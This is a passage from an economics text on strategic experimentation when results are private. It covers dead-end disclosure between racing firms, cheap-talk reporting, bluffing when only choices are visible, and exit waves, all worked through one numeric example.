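Firms also have a reason to be secretive in this version, but the advantage comes from having a policy of secrecy before any failure occurs. A firm known to hide its failures learns from an open rival without teaching it anything, and can wait longer before the rival becomes a threat. A reward for disclosure can offset this advantage, but a very large one leads both firms to disclose, and the race between them then eliminates the benefit. The reward that maximises the firms' joint payoff makes each equally likely to choose openness or secrecy, so often only one is open.

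The firms must also be able to prove their failures. If they could claim failures without proof, each would say the project was bad to scare the other away. In Akcigit and Liu's model, a firm that found a dead end would instead want to claim that it was promising.

### Selling a dead end

A firm that would lose by revealing a dead end for free might sell the information instead. At the start of the race, hiding the dead end gains the slow firm \$4.5 million and costs the fast firm about \$48 million, so any price between those figures would leave both better off.

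Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 why information is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it, they have no reason to pay. News of a dead end is even harder to sell, because the offer itself reveals the failure. A firm that had succeeded would have patented the result, so a firm offering to sell news about a line of research has presumably found that it is a dead end.

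Akcigit and Liu propose a mediator that both firms sign up with before either has found anything. A firm that finds a dead end can report it to the mediator, with proof, at any time. The rival then pays the reporting firm a price fixed in advance, using money the rival has already deposited. The payment passes from one firm to the other, so the scheme needs no subsidy. Let $q_1$ be what the slow firm receives for a report and $q_2$ what the fast firm receives.

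The payment must be large enough to stop a firm that finds a dead end from walking away and using that knowledge in secret. For the slow firm, $q_1$ must at least equal the gain from hiding the dead end, calculated in the previous section. The fast firm's minimum is slightly lower.

A firm must also have no reason to stay in the scheme but delay its report. For the fast firm, the condition is

$$(\lambda_1+r)\,q_2 + \lambda_1 q_1 \ge \frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2(s-c)}{\Lambda+r}.$$

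The right side is the monthly gain from keeping the slow firm off the safe line. The left side is the monthly cost of waiting. The fast firm loses the interest on its payment, and at rate $\lambda_1$ the slow firm finds the dead end and reports it first, in which case the fast firm loses $q_2$ and also has to pay $q_1$. The slow firm faces the same condition with the roles reversed.

Finally, before either firm has found anything, both must prefer the scheme to secrecy. Some pair of prices always achieves this, because sharing raises the firms' joint payoff. When all these conditions hold, both firms report a dead end immediately and otherwise act as the planner would want.

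Akcigit and Liu calculate the cheapest payments that satisfy the conditions for different values of the safe line.

| Net return on the safe line | Payment to the slow firm | Payment to the fast firm | Joint payoff recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$1 | \$0.50 | \$0.20 | \$19.3 million |
| \$1 million | \$0.5 million | \$0.2 million | \$19.6 million |
| \$10 million | \$4.7 million | \$1.8 million | \$22 million |

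The payments are small because they only have to outweigh what an experimenter gains by hiding a failure, which is much less than what the rival loses. At the calibrated net return of \$24 million, the same conditions give payments of about \$11.4 million and \$4.3 million.

Akcigit and Liu say that the slow firm receives more because disclosure brings a stronger competitor onto the safe line. Their conditions point to another reason. With a net return of \$1 million, walking away with a dead end is worth almost the same to both firms, about \$0.19 million. But the fast firm has little fear that its slower rival will report first, so it is more tempted to delay. Raising $q_1$, the amount it would owe if it waited too long, deters it.

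The scheme depends on verifiable failures, and Akcigit and Liu assume that a firm can prove a dead end with its data. This is plausible for a compound that turns out to be toxic, but much less so for an approach that has merely not worked yet, because a firm could stop early and claim the payment.

The mediator would also need to know each firm's speed and the value of the safe line to set the prices. And Akcigit and Liu assume that if one firm leaves the scheme, the other's belief about the risky line doesn't suddenly change, although a real rival might well suspect that the firm had found something. They offer the scheme as a test of how far the idea of trading dead ends can go, not as a practical proposal, and note that some academic fields already reward dead ends by publishing impossibility results.

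## Private results when experimenters can talk

Akcigit and Liu's firms hide a dead end because each wants the next prize for itself. Parties that aren't competing for a prize have no reason to hide a failure, but they may still free-ride on each other's trials. Heidhues and colleagues study how private results affect this free-riding in a model where two parties simultaneously choose between the safe and the risky option in each period. Each sees the other's choice but not its result. Before choosing, they can exchange cheap talk.

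Their example is two diners with the same tastes and an unfamiliar dish on the menu. Each can order the dish, see whether the other orders it again, or ask the other what it was like. Neither diner benefits from the other having a bad meal or is harmed by the other having a good one.

In this model, experimenters can do at least as well with private results as with public ones, and often better, even though they have to rely on each other's word.

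### Why a party would tell the truth

Suppose the two parties report honestly after every trial, and one has just succeeded. That party knows the option is good and will use it in every later period, whatever the other does. Its profit doesn't depend on the other's choices, so it loses nothing by announcing the success.

A party whose trials have all failed has more reason to lie, since claiming a success would keep the other party using the risky option, and the liar would like to learn from those extra trials. But it can't learn from them if the other party believes the claim. The other party would then be certain that the option is good, so it would keep using it whatever its own results and have nothing further to report. The liar would be in the same position as a party experimenting alone, which it could have reached anyway by ignoring the other's reports.

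Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and Heidhues and colleagues conclude that any pattern of trials the parties could reach in equilibrium with public results can also be reached with private ones. In another equilibrium, neither party believes the other's messages, so neither has a reason to send honest ones, and they have to learn what they can by watching each other.

### Eight trials instead of seven

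In the running example, a trial costs 1, a good option pays 10 with probability 0.2, the discount factor is 0.9 and the prior is 0.5. The planner orders seven trials when the parties take turns and eight when they move at the same time.

Suppose the planner treats both parties alike and is deciding whether to order one last round, with a trial by each. At least one trial succeeds with probability $p\lambda(2-\lambda)$, and both parties then profit in every later period. Expressed as an average per period for each party, the round breaks even when

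$$(1-\delta)(p\lambda m - c) + \delta p\lambda(2-\lambda)g = 0,$$

which gives the cut-off

$$p^{sc} = \frac{c(1-\delta)}{c(1-\delta) + g\,(1-\delta+\delta\lambda(2-\lambda))}.$$

Here that is 0.1/0.524, or about 0.191. After six failures the belief is 0.208, so the planner orders a fourth round. After eight failures the belief is 0.144, and both parties stop.

With alternating moves, the planner knew that the seventh trial had failed before deciding on the eighth, which would then have cost 0.65 and brought the pair 0.64. With simultaneous moves, the planner has to decide on both trials while the belief is still 0.208. The eighth trial then costs 0.58 and adds 0.60, after allowing for the chance that the seventh succeeds and makes it redundant. The difference is small, but a planner with the option of ordering a trial from only one party would also choose eight here.

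Without a planner, public results lead to five or six trials, so the shortfall is at least two.

### Reporting only once

Heidhues and colleagues show that the parties can close this gap by keeping their results to themselves for a while. Each runs a trial in each of the first four periods without revealing anything about the results. At the start of the fifth period, each announces whether it has had a success. If either has, both use the risky option from then on, and otherwise both stop.

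The parties lose nothing by waiting until the fifth period to share news of a success, since it wouldn't change anyone's choice before then. The planner would keep both parties on the risky option for the first four periods whatever happened, because it is worth testing after a run of failures and worth using after a success.

The delay changes what each party believes when its turn comes to pay for a trial. The table shows how the plan unfolds for one party when every trial fails.

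| Start of period | Belief when it knows only its own failures | Belief if it knew all the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.390 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| 4 | 0.339 | 0.208 |
| 5, after the reports | 0.144 | 0.144 |

A party working alone stops running trials when its belief falls below 0.263. If the parties shared every failure, their beliefs would be below that level by the fourth period, and neither would want to run another trial. When each party knows only its own failures, its belief is still 0.339 at that point, high enough that it would be willing to run a trial even alone.

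The late report also rewards a party for finishing, since a party that completes its four trials gets the results of four more. The plan is worth 5.46 to the pair, compared with 5.14 for five public trials run without delay and 5.38 for six. Two isolated parties would expect only 3.97 between them. (These values differ slightly from the earlier ones for alternating moves because both parties now act at the start of each period.) The plan also lowers the risk of abandoning a good option to 17%, from 33% with five public trials.

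The secrecy that helps here is temporary. Each experimenter hides both successes and failures, then reveals everything before anyone decides whether to stop. If they never compared results, they would be in the same position as experimenters working alone.

The plan also needs successful parties to keep quiet until the agreed date, although they gain nothing by waiting. If one party always announced a success at once, the other would infer from silence that the first party's trials had failed, and would lose confidence faster. Heidhues and colleagues note that the plan still works if successes can be proved, because a successful party doesn't mind holding back its proof either.

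### Punishing a party that skips a trial

Delay alone doesn't make everyone run their share of the trials. Suppose a party has had three failures by the start of the fourth period. If it runs its last trial and then hears the other party's report, it expects to earn 1.73 from that point on. If it skips the trial and still hears the report, it expects 1.80. The trial costs 0.32, and most of what it might reveal will come out anyway from the other party's four trials.

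Choices are public, so if one party skips a trial, the other can see it. In the equilibrium that Heidhues and colleagues construct, the other party infers that the skipper has already had a success and grown careless. The other party then becomes certain that the option is good, uses it in every later period and never reports anything useful again. The skipper has to continue alone, and in the example its expected payoff drops to 0.34, so it does better to run the trial.

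This threat can't work in the first period, since a party that has run no trials can't have had a success. If a party skips the first trial, the parties switch to reporting after every trial and free-ride as they would with public results. In the example, each party expects 2.73 from following the plan and at most 2.45 from skipping it at the first trial. Running the first trial also brings no immediate loss on average, because its expected immediate return is zero at a prior of 0.5.

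The result requires the parties to start out sufficiently optimistic, because with a much lower prior the first trial would have a lower expected immediate payoff and a party might prefer to skip it. Heidhues and colleagues show that the required prior is somewhat below the belief at which a trial breaks even immediately, which is 0.5 here, so the example qualifies. If periods are short enough, any prior above the planner's cut-off is enough, since skipping one brief trial saves very little and still spoils the plan.

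### Are the punishing beliefs plausible?

The threat depends on one party treating the other's skipped trial as proof that the other has had a success. This inference is odd, because a party that has had a success knows that the risky option is better and would lose money by playing safe. Heidhues and colleagues themselves call the belief "somewhat unusual" and accept that it may not convince everyone. Renault and colleagues rule such beliefs out.

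The belief also can't be corrected, because Bayes' rule never lowers a probability of exactly 1. If the option is bad, the other party keeps paying 1 per period forever, however many failures it sees. A real laboratory would probably start to doubt its inference after a dozen failures. The skipper could then learn something by watching whether the laboratory stopped, and the punishment would be somewhat weaker.

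Heidhues and colleagues therefore give a second construction using what they call pessimistic beliefs. When a party that is still unsure sees the other skip a trial, it must now assume that all of the other's earlier trials failed. The two then report honestly and continue as they would with public results.

This response is much milder, so the parties need another reason to run their trials. As long as a party's belief stays above 0.5, each trial is immediately profitable on average. Until the report, each party learns only from its own failures, so its belief falls slowly. If the prior is high enough, the parties can finish all the trials the planner wants before either's belief drops below 0.5.

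Under Heidhues and colleagues' definition, a prior of about 0.83 is enough in the example. Each party then runs seven trials, and its belief is still slightly above 0.5 after seven failures of its own. The two parties run fourteen trials in total, compared with twelve or thirteen under public results.

The example's original prior of 0.5 is too low for this construction. A single failure lowers a party's belief to 0.444, after which every trial costs money. If skipping a trial in the fourth period only led both parties to report honestly, the skipper would get the 1.80 calculated above and would gain by skipping. Heidhues and colleagues point out that harsher responses could extend the range of priors, so the eight-trial plan may be supported in some other way. But their own support for it at 0.5 relies on the stranger beliefs.

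Shortening the periods doesn't make the milder version work. Each failure becomes less informative, but a party still becomes discouraged after the same amount of time, and the plan has to finish within that time. The evidence for delayed reporting is therefore strongest when the parties begin with a promising option. If the option is unlikely to succeed, they need a threat that they might not carry out.

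### Larger groups

In the published version of the model, Heidhues and colleagues require a sufficiently optimistic prior and a probability of success per trial that is not too high for the result to hold. The parties need only two possible messages, such as "success" and "no success".

In the 2012 working version, the condition on the success probability matters only when there are more than two parties. The proof has to show that the parties do worse by falling back on public-style reporting than by following the plan. With two parties, a free extra result always helps them, even if it is a failure. With three or more, one extra failure can cancel a whole round of trials, and the group may lose more information than it gained. This breaks a step in the proof, but the step holds again if each trial has only a small chance of success.

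A low success probability also keeps the plan close to the true optimum. Because the plan treats everyone alike, a group of ten can only run trials in multiples of ten, even though the best number for the final round might be three. This rounding hardly matters when each trial reveals little.

More parties make the version with pessimistic beliefs easier to sustain. A larger group gathers the evidence it needs in fewer rounds, so each member sees fewer failures of its own before the report and is more optimistic when it runs its last trial. At a prior of 0.83 in the example, the planner wants seven trials each from two parties but only four each from four parties. With public results, by contrast, the total number of trials stays between the single-party number and that number plus one for each additional party, leaving aside priors exactly on the cut-off.

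### When a failure is conclusive

Heidhues and colleagues also briefly consider failures that prove the option bad, such as a surprising impossibility result in a research project. They assume that a good option produces successes more often than a bad one produces conclusive failures, so an ordinary failure is still discouraging.

A party that finds a dead end is willing to disclose it immediately, because it can gain nothing more from the option and loses nothing if the other party stops. Akcigit and Liu's firms differ because a rival that stops could compete with them for a safe prize.

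It is now best for the parties to announce a dead end at once, since every further trial is wasted, but to wait until the agreed date to announce a success. If one party skips a trial after the first period, the other concludes that the option is bad and stops as well, so the party that skipped can no longer benefit from the other's work. This conclusion is more natural now, because a party that had found a dead end would stop.

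Knoepfle and Salmi (2024), in *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, reach a similar policy for a setting in which a designer who wants to maximise welfare controls the flow of information. People put off adopting a new technology so that they can free-ride on early adopters. The designer can speed up adoption by disclosing bad news openly and delaying good news. They find that this policy makes everyone better off, and they compare it to rules that require prompt reports of fatal breakdowns.

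In both models, then, delaying good news can be useful, but neither gives a party a reason to withhold a conclusive failure while others continue to pay for trials.

### What rivalry would change

A successful party doesn't care whether the other also uses the option, so it neither gains nor loses by reporting truthfully. If its profit fell from 1 per period to 0.9 whenever both used the option, it would gain by claiming to have failed so that the other would stop.

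Concealing a success would gain little as long as choices stayed visible. The other party would see the party that reported failure still using the risky option in the next period and infer that it had succeeded, so the lie would bring in 0.1 for only one period. If choices were hidden too, as they are between Akcigit and Liu's firms, the successful party could keep the advantage for much longer. But even the small gain is enough to end honest reporting in the form described here, because nothing in the model offsets it. Real collaborators may value their reputations or each other's goodwill, and either could be enough to keep them honest.

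Rivalry can also reverse the ranking of private and public results. Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues point out that nobody in the model with cheap talk gains by announcing a result first, whereas in their own model the first scientist to publish takes all the credit. They find that public results lead to more experimentation and higher welfare when a breakthrough may be impossible and would be rare even if possible, and experiments often produce nothing.

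The reason is that open results help the scientists coordinate. A scientist who has a modest finding and can see that the rival has nothing to publish yet can safely keep looking for something better. If results are private, the same scientist has to consider that the rival may be about to publish, and may rush to publish first. Private results can therefore make the scientists stop at the first opportunity, whereas in the model without rivalry they made the parties more willing to continue.

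### How much of this depends on talk?

If play goes as planned, each party sends only one informative message. Heidhues and colleagues note that the parties could replace these messages with one round of play in which each uses the risky option only if it has had a success. Each would then infer the other's result from its choice.

Messages are more useful when something goes wrong. After a skipped trial, honest reporting gives the parties a simple way to continue with the beliefs they would have if results were public. Without it, each party has to work out what the other has inferred from every choice so far, including what the other thinks the first has inferred. Heidhues and colleagues left that case open. In their 2016 survey of the field, *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, Hörner and Skrzypacz still described the problem of visible actions and hidden outcomes as "largely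 unsolved".

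## Private results when experimenters can only watch each other

Renault and colleagues study experimenters who see each other's choices but not each other's results, and who can't send messages. Suppose two diners are in this position and one orders an unfamiliar dish again. The second order suggests that the first diner liked the dish, and the other diner has no other evidence of whether they did. But the first diner may have ordered it again to influence what the other believes.

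The running example uses their model. When two parties take turns and results are public, they try a bad option five times, while a planner would order seven trials.

### Hiding a failure by continuing

A party that succeeds uses the risky option from then on. So when one party keeps using the risky option, the other can't tell whether that party has succeeded or is still experimenting. The other party gives some weight to both possibilities, so it is more optimistic than it would be if it had seen the failures.

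This gives a party that has failed a reason to keep running trials. Another trial makes it look successful, which may persuade the other party to run a trial too. If that trial works, the other party will stick with the risky option, and the first party will see this and learn that the option is good. The value of today's trial therefore includes both its own chance of success and the chance of learning from a second trial that the first party doesn't have to run itself.

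The idea resembles the older encouragement effect, in which a pioneer experiments to draw others back in. Hörner and Skrzypacz explain that this effect vanishes when results are public and one success settles the question, because a failed trial then lowers everyone's belief and can't bring anyone back. When results are private, the other party sees the trial but not the failure, and its belief may rise.

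In Akcigit and Liu's model, a firm can hide a dead end just by saying nothing. Here, a party has to run another trial to hide a failure, and it would do so only if it still had some hope for the option. A party that knew the option was bad would stop, because it would have nothing to learn from the other's trials.

### At least as many trials as with public results

Renault and colleagues first prove that parties with private results give a bad option at least as many trials as parties with public results, which means at least five in the running example. This holds in every Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no party can gain by changing its own strategy, so it can include threats that a party wouldn't want to carry out.

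A party's belief is never lower than it would be if it knew about every failure. So as long as the belief it would have with that knowledge is above the single-party cut-off of 0.263, the parties can't both stop for good, just as with public results.

Renault and colleagues show that two parties can't mislead each other forever, each taking the other's persistence as a sign of success. If both would carry on whatever their results, neither would learn anything from seeing the other continue. Each party's own failures would keep lowering its belief until a trial wasn't worth running even if it were certain to reveal the truth. In the example, this happens when the belief falls below 0.091, after eleven failures.

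The parties may still run far more than five trials. In one simple Nash equilibrium, each party runs five trials whatever happens, and afterwards uses the risky option only if it has had a success. The parties' next choices therefore reveal their results, much like the late reports in the model with cheap talk. If one party uses the safe option too early, the other uses the risky option forever and reveals nothing more through its choices.

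This threat can also support longer plans, because a party that runs a few extra trials learns all of the other's results at the end. A condition in the December 2025 version of the paper implies that plans of up to eight trials each are Nash equilibria in the running example. The pair's expected payoff is 5.07 when each party runs five trials, slightly more than the 5.03 they would get with public results. When each runs eight, it falls to 4.05, close to the 3.87 they would get in complete isolation.

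### What a party reveals by playing safe

The threat in these plans is implausible because it would make sense only if a party read the other's safe choice as a sign of success. Heidhues and colleagues used the same odd inference in their first construction.

Renault and colleagues rule it out by requiring what they call reasonable beliefs. When a party chooses the safe option, the other must conclude that all of its trials so far have failed. If the party returns to the risky option at its next turn, the other must not treat the return as evidence of success, since a successful party wouldn't have paused. In all other cases, the parties update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

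Given the strategies, these rules determine what each party believes after any sequence of choices. They are fairly uncontroversial, because several standard methods of excluding implausible equilibria already imply them. An equilibrium with reasonable beliefs always exists, although the parties may have to randomise.

### When a bluff is worth its cost

Suppose one party has failed and the other has just played safe. If the first party also plays safe, both will stop for good. If it bluffs by running one more trial, the other will respond with its own trial, and both will then stop unless one of the two trials succeeds. How optimistic must the first party be for the bluff to be worthwhile?

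At belief $p$, its own trial is worth the same as the last trial of a party on its own. But with probability $p(1-\lambda)\lambda$ that trial fails and the other's succeeds. The party then earns $g$ per period as well, starting one period later than after a success of its own, because it has to see the other party use the risky option again. Expressed as an average per period, the bluff breaks even when

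$$(1-\delta)(p\lambda m-c)+\delta p\lambda g+\delta^2p(1-\lambda)\lambda g=0.$$

Solving for $p$ gives what Renault and colleagues call the encouragement cut-off:

$$\hat p=\frac{c(1-\delta)}{c(1-\delta)+g\,\bigl(1-\delta+\delta\lambda(1+\delta(1-\lambda))\bigr)}.$$

In the running example, $\hat p$ is 0.1/0.5096, or about 0.196. After six failures the belief is 0.208, and another trial loses 0.58 on average. The party's own chance of success is worth 0.37 and the other's trial is worth 0.27, for a total of 0.64, so bluffing is worthwhile. After a seventh failure, the loss rises to 0.65 and the total falls to 0.54, so bluffing is no longer worthwhile.

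A party with a belief between 0.196 and 0.263 would therefore run a trial if doing so bought it another one, but not otherwise.

In the example, the planner's cut-off is 0.176, slightly below the bluffing party's, and Renault and colleagues prove that the two cut-offs are always less than two failures apart. The planner weighs the cost of one trial against its benefit to two parties, while a bluffing party weighs the cost of one trial against the benefit to itself of two trials. These comparisons are similar, so a party that wants only to learn from the other has nearly the planner's incentives. Its cut-off is a little higher because the other party's result arrives late and adds nothing if its own trial has already succeeded.

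### Between the planner's number and twice that number

The strongest results concern pure equilibria, in which neither party randomises. Let $N^{**}$ be the planner's number of trials. If the prior is above the single-party cut-off and beliefs are reasonable, the number of trials $N$ that a bad option receives in a pure equilibrium satisfies

$$N^{**}-2\le N\le 2N^{**}.$$

For the lower bound, suppose the parties plan to stop while the belief is still above the encouragement cut-off. The party that runs the last planned trial is meant to stop if that trial fails. If it runs another, the other party will conclude that the trial succeeded and start using the risky option. The first party would gain from this bluff, so the plan can't be an equilibrium. Experimentation must therefore continue until the belief is at or below the encouragement cut-off. Reaching that cut-off takes at most two fewer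 failures than reaching the planner's cut-off.

The upper bound holds because no party experiments once its own belief is below the encouragement cut-off. Renault and colleagues prove that if a single bluff isn't worthwhile, a longer series of bluffs isn't either. In a pure equilibrium, a party that sees the other continue either learns nothing or becomes certain that the other has succeeded. Until then, its own failures bring its belief below the cut-off after at most $N^{**}$ trials. Two parties can therefore run at most $2N^{**}$ trials between them.

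In the running example, the belief falls below 0.196 at the seventh failure, so a pure equilibrium would have between 7 and 14 trials. The example has no pure equilibrium, as the next part explains, but there is one when the two experimenters are less patient.

If the costs and prizes stay the same but the discount factor falls to 0.5 and the prior rises to 0.7, the parties would run five trials with public results, and the planner would order six. When results are private, there is a pure equilibrium in which each party runs five trials, for a total of ten.

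During those ten trials, neither party learns anything from watching the other, because both would continue whatever their results. After four failures of its own, a party's belief is 0.489, and a fifth trial loses 0.02 on average. The second party will see at its next turn whether the first has succeeded, but it still runs its fifth trial, because the trial adds 0.03 in later profits. After five failures, the first party's belief is 0.433, just below the encouragement cut-off of 0.439. A bluff would lose 0.13 and bring in 0.12, so the party stops.

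The limit of twice the planner's number can't be lowered in general. Renault and colleagues construct cases with a discount factor of 0.5 and a success probability of $1/(2n)$, in which each of the two parties runs $n$ trials. As $n$ grows, the ratio of the planner's total to $n$ approaches 1, so the parties together run almost twice as many trials as they should. With more than two parties, they say, the limit would be the planner's number multiplied by the number of parties.

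### When the parties have to randomise

Pure equilibria often don't exist. To see why, suppose the discount factor is again 0.9, but parties A and B start with a prior of 0.27, just above the single-party cut-off. A runs a trial, which fails and lowers its belief to 0.228, while B plays safe. What should A do next?

Suppose A's strategy is to stop after a failure. Then a second trial would convince B that A had succeeded, and B would start using the risky option. A's belief is above 0.196, so A would gain by bluffing, that is, by running a second trial after a failure.

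Suppose instead that A's strategy is to run a second trial whatever happened in the first. Then B would learn nothing from seeing the second trial, and would rather wait for A's results than pay for a trial of its own. A would get no help from B, and A's belief is below 0.263, so A would do better to stop.

Neither strategy works, so A has to randomize. In the December version's equilibrium, A bluffs after a failure about 44% of the time in this example. When B sees the second trial, its belief rises from 0.27 to 0.317, which leaves it indifferent between running a trial and waiting. B then runs one about 45% of the time, which makes A indifferent about bluffing. A bad option gets one trial 56% of the time, two trials 24% of the time and three trials 20% of the time.

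Renault and colleagues' theorem implies that, with these costs, prizes and patience, no pure equilibrium with reasonable beliefs exists for any prior between 0.234 and 0.291. The running example has the same problem, even though it starts at 0.5. If five trials fail and both parties then play safe, each has a belief of 0.247, which puts them in the same position as two parties who start with that prior. An equilibrium has to specify what they would do at that point, even if they never expect to reach it. A higher prior wouldn't help, because a single failure can't lower the belief enough to skip the whole range.

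In the running example, the theorems therefore don't guarantee that a bad option gets between 7 and 14 trials. With reasonable beliefs, it always gets at least five trials and has some chance of getting seven or more. The limit of 14 may not hold, because its proof assumes that beliefs don't rise gradually. When parties randomise, a party's belief can rise without reaching certainty, as B's does when it sees A's second trial.

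### Too few trials or too many

Concealment has opposite effects in the two smaller examples. The table shows the pair's expected joint payoff from the first move. These payoffs can be compared within each example but not between the two, because the parties are more patient in one than in the other.

| Example | Results | Trials of a bad option | Chance of abandoning a good option | Joint payoff |
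|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient pair, prior 0.27 | Public | 1 | 80% | 0.54 |
| | Private | 1 to 3, average 1.6 | 70% | 0.59 |
| | Planner | 3 | 51% | 0.88 |
| Impatient pair, prior 0.7 | Public | 5 | 33% | 1.41 |
| | Private | 10 | 11% | 1.38 |
| | Planner | 6 | 26% | 1.42 |

The patient pair experiments too little when results are public, and keeping results private partly corrects this. But A still stops after one trial more than half the time, with a belief above the encouragement cut-off. Renault and colleagues' conclusion that experimentation doesn't fall far short of the planner's number applies only to pure equilibria, and this example has none.

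The impatient pair runs only one trial too few when results are public, whereas with private results it runs four too many because each party repeats failures that the other has already had. Privacy makes the parties much less likely to abandon a good option, but they care too little about the future for this to make up for the extra trials. The loss is small, about 2% of their payoff, but this excludes any harm to others. The extra trials would matter more if, for instance, each trial of a bad option also injured patients.

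Whether concealment helps therefore depends partly on how large the shortage would be if results were public. It also depends on which equilibrium the parties reach, which the theory doesn't settle. Renault and colleagues say a complete description of the equilibria with reasonable beliefs seems out of reach.

### Which assumptions matter

The bluff works because the parties aren't rivals. Each party wants the other to experiment so that it can learn from the results, and it loses nothing if the other profits from the option. In a race for a single prize, persuading a rival that the option is good would attract competition, so a party might prefer to look unsuccessful.

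Conclusive successes also matter because a party that has succeeded never has a reason to stop, so a safe choice proves that its trials have failed. If a success were only encouraging, a party might succeed once, fail repeatedly and then give up, and the other party would find its safe choice much harder to interpret.

The two parties must also be unable to turn their choices into a code. Renault and colleagues assume that time moves in steps, so every signal takes a turn and may cost money. In continuous time, a party could signal its results by switching options for an instant, losing almost no time or money, which would bring back cheap talk. The model therefore fits slow and expensive decisions, such as starting another clinical trial, better than choices that a party can reverse within minutes.

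Renault and colleagues consider the other simplifications less important. They say that allowing more than two parties, or letting the parties move at the same time, wouldn't change the results much but would make the analysis harder to follow.

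## What a rival's irreversible exit reveals

The parties in Renault and colleagues' model can play safe for a turn and then come back. But Moscarini and Squintani (2010) point out in *Competitive experimentation with private information* that when a firm abandons a line of research, it dismisses its team, closes its facilities and rarely returns. If leaving is final and everyone can see it, the parties learn something from who has left and who remains, even when all results stay private.

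### Why a rival's presence is good news

*Social Learning in One-Arm Bandit Problems* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2004), the working version of their 2007 article, gives the example of fishermen who go out at night. Each can count the boats still at sea but can't see what they have caught. The boats don't compete for fish, so the other boats matter to a fisherman only as a sign of how good the fishing is.

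In the model, each party uses a risky option until it exits permanently. Each period, it receives a private payoff that is positive on average if the option is good and negative on average if the option is bad. A single payoff can be strong evidence that the option is good or bad, but it can't prove either.

Rosenberg and colleagues show that in every equilibrium the parties follow cut-offs. A party works out its belief from its own results alone and leaves when that belief falls below a certain level. The level depends on the date and on whether and when the rival has left. This simple rule works because, for an option of given quality, one party's luck has nothing to do with the other's. While the rival is still there, Bayes' rule therefore gives

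$$\text{odds of good} = \text{odds from own results} \times \frac{P(\text{rival still there} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{rival still there} \mid \text{bad})}.$$

The fraction doesn't depend on the party's own results, so better results always make it more optimistic. The parties don't need to randomise, because payoffs vary continuously and a party is almost never exactly at its cut-off.

The fraction is also never below 1, since a rival that follows cut-offs tends to leave sooner when the option is bad. Seeing the rival stay therefore either raises a party's belief that the option is good or leaves it unchanged. With two parties, the cut-offs fall the longer the rival stays, and they are always below the single-party cut-off. For at least one party they approach zero, so the longer its rival stays, the worse its own results must be to make it leave.

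Rosenberg and colleagues prove that two parties can't keep each other in a bad option forever. If a rival were never going to leave, its presence would eventually stop being informative. The other party would then have only its own results to go on, and if the option were bad, those results would sooner or later lead it to leave. If the option is good, there is some chance that neither party ever leaves.

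With a very large number of parties, they learn almost immediately whether the option is good or bad. Some leave after their first payoff, and more leave if the option is bad, so the remaining parties can infer which it is from the share that leaves. Because the parties expect this, a party leaves at that first decision only if it is too pessimistic to pay for one more period to learn which it is. With the costs and prizes of the running example, that means a belief below 0.091. Only parties that abandon a good option at that point suffer a lasting loss.

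### Ten trials instead of seven

That quick resolution occurs only if a single bad result is enough to make a party leave. In the running example, a party experimenting alone gives up only after five failures. Suppose parties A and B take turns, A moves first, results are private, and leaving is final.

In one equilibrium, each party runs five trials whatever happens, so neither learns anything from the other's presence during that time. If all five of A's trials have failed, A's belief is 0.247, which is below the single-party cut-off, so A leaves.

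If B has also failed five times, its belief based on its own results is 0.247 too. B infers five more failures from A's exit, so its belief drops to 0.097 and it leaves at once. The bad option has now had ten trials, whereas a planner would have stopped after seven, or eight with simultaneous moves.

A's exit saves B no trials, since B was about to give up anyway. B benefits when A stays, because that proves A has succeeded. B's risk of abandoning a good option falls from 33% to 11%, while A's remains at 33%. The pair's expected payoff is 4.49, compared with 3.87 in complete isolation and 5.03 with public results if nobody stalls.

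### Waiting to see who leaves

B does better than A only because A has to decide first. In *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game* (2010, published 2011), Murto and Välimäki ask what happens when identical parties decide at the same time and each would like to see what the others do.

In the running example, both parties have a belief of 0.247 after five failures. If each expected the other to leave unless it had succeeded, each would want to stay for one more period. The extra trial would lose 0.51 on average, but seeing its result and learning whether the other had succeeded are together worth 1.64. If neither was going to leave, staying would not reveal whether the other had succeeded, and each would do better to leave.

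So they randomise, and the model's conditions imply that each party leaves with a probability of about 47%. If both stay and fail again, each gives some weight to the possibility that the other has succeeded, so its belief rises to 0.295 and it runs at least one more trial before it considers leaving again. A bad option therefore gets ten trials 22% of the time, eleven 50% of the time and fourteen or more 28% of the time.

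Murto and Välimäki prove that this kind of game has only one symmetric equilibrium, in which each party expects the same payoff as it would get alone. When nobody is about to leave, a party learns nothing by watching. When parties are leaving at random, each is indifferent between staying and going, so staying is worth nothing. The two parties in the example can therefore expect a combined 3.97, the same as if they could not observe each other. Watching makes them less likely to abandon a good option, but they also stay too long with a bad one, which cancels the entire benefit. If the parties have different costs, those with low costs gain from watching.

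*On Games of Strategic Experimentation* (Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille, 2010) finds a similar result for two parties in continuous time. A party leaves exactly when its belief, including what it has inferred from the other, reaches the single-party cut-off. The only sudden news it could get by watching the other for another moment is that the other has left, which would make it more inclined to leave, so only the chance of its own success can justify waiting.

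### Waves of exits

Murto and Välimäki also consider the case of more parties and very short periods, where exits are rare most of the time. A party's own lack of success makes it more pessimistic, but seeing that nobody else has left makes it more optimistic by the same amount, so its belief stays at the single-party cut-off.

When a party leaves, the others learn that it had no success. Their beliefs fall below the cut-off, so each has a reason to leave too. But if they all planned to leave at once, any one of them would gain by waiting a moment to see how many others left. So each leaves with some probability, and every further exit makes the rest more pessimistic. Murto and Välimäki call this an exit wave. It ends when a moment passes without an exit, which restores the remaining parties' confidence, or when every party without a success has left, which they call a collapse.

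The timing of the collapse stays random even with thousands of parties. Suppose the option has the same quality for everyone. A very large group never collapses if the option is good, and if it is bad, the collapse comes at the same rate at which a good option would bring each party a success. The two rates have to match because a party without a success keeps a constant belief until it either succeeds or sees the collapse. If one event were more likely than the other, the absence of both would be informative and the belief would drift.

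For example, suppose a good option takes five years on average to bring a party its first success. A large group will then stay with a bad option an average of five years longer than an isolated party would. There is a 37% chance that it will stay more than five years longer, and a 14% chance that it will stay more than ten years longer.

Murto and Välimäki's main theorem on timing states that if the option is good, the number of parties that leave too early stays limited however large the group is, so almost everyone makes the right choice. If the option is bad, the parties leave too late. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning in a Model of Exit*, adds that everyone's payoff is well below what they could reach by sharing information.

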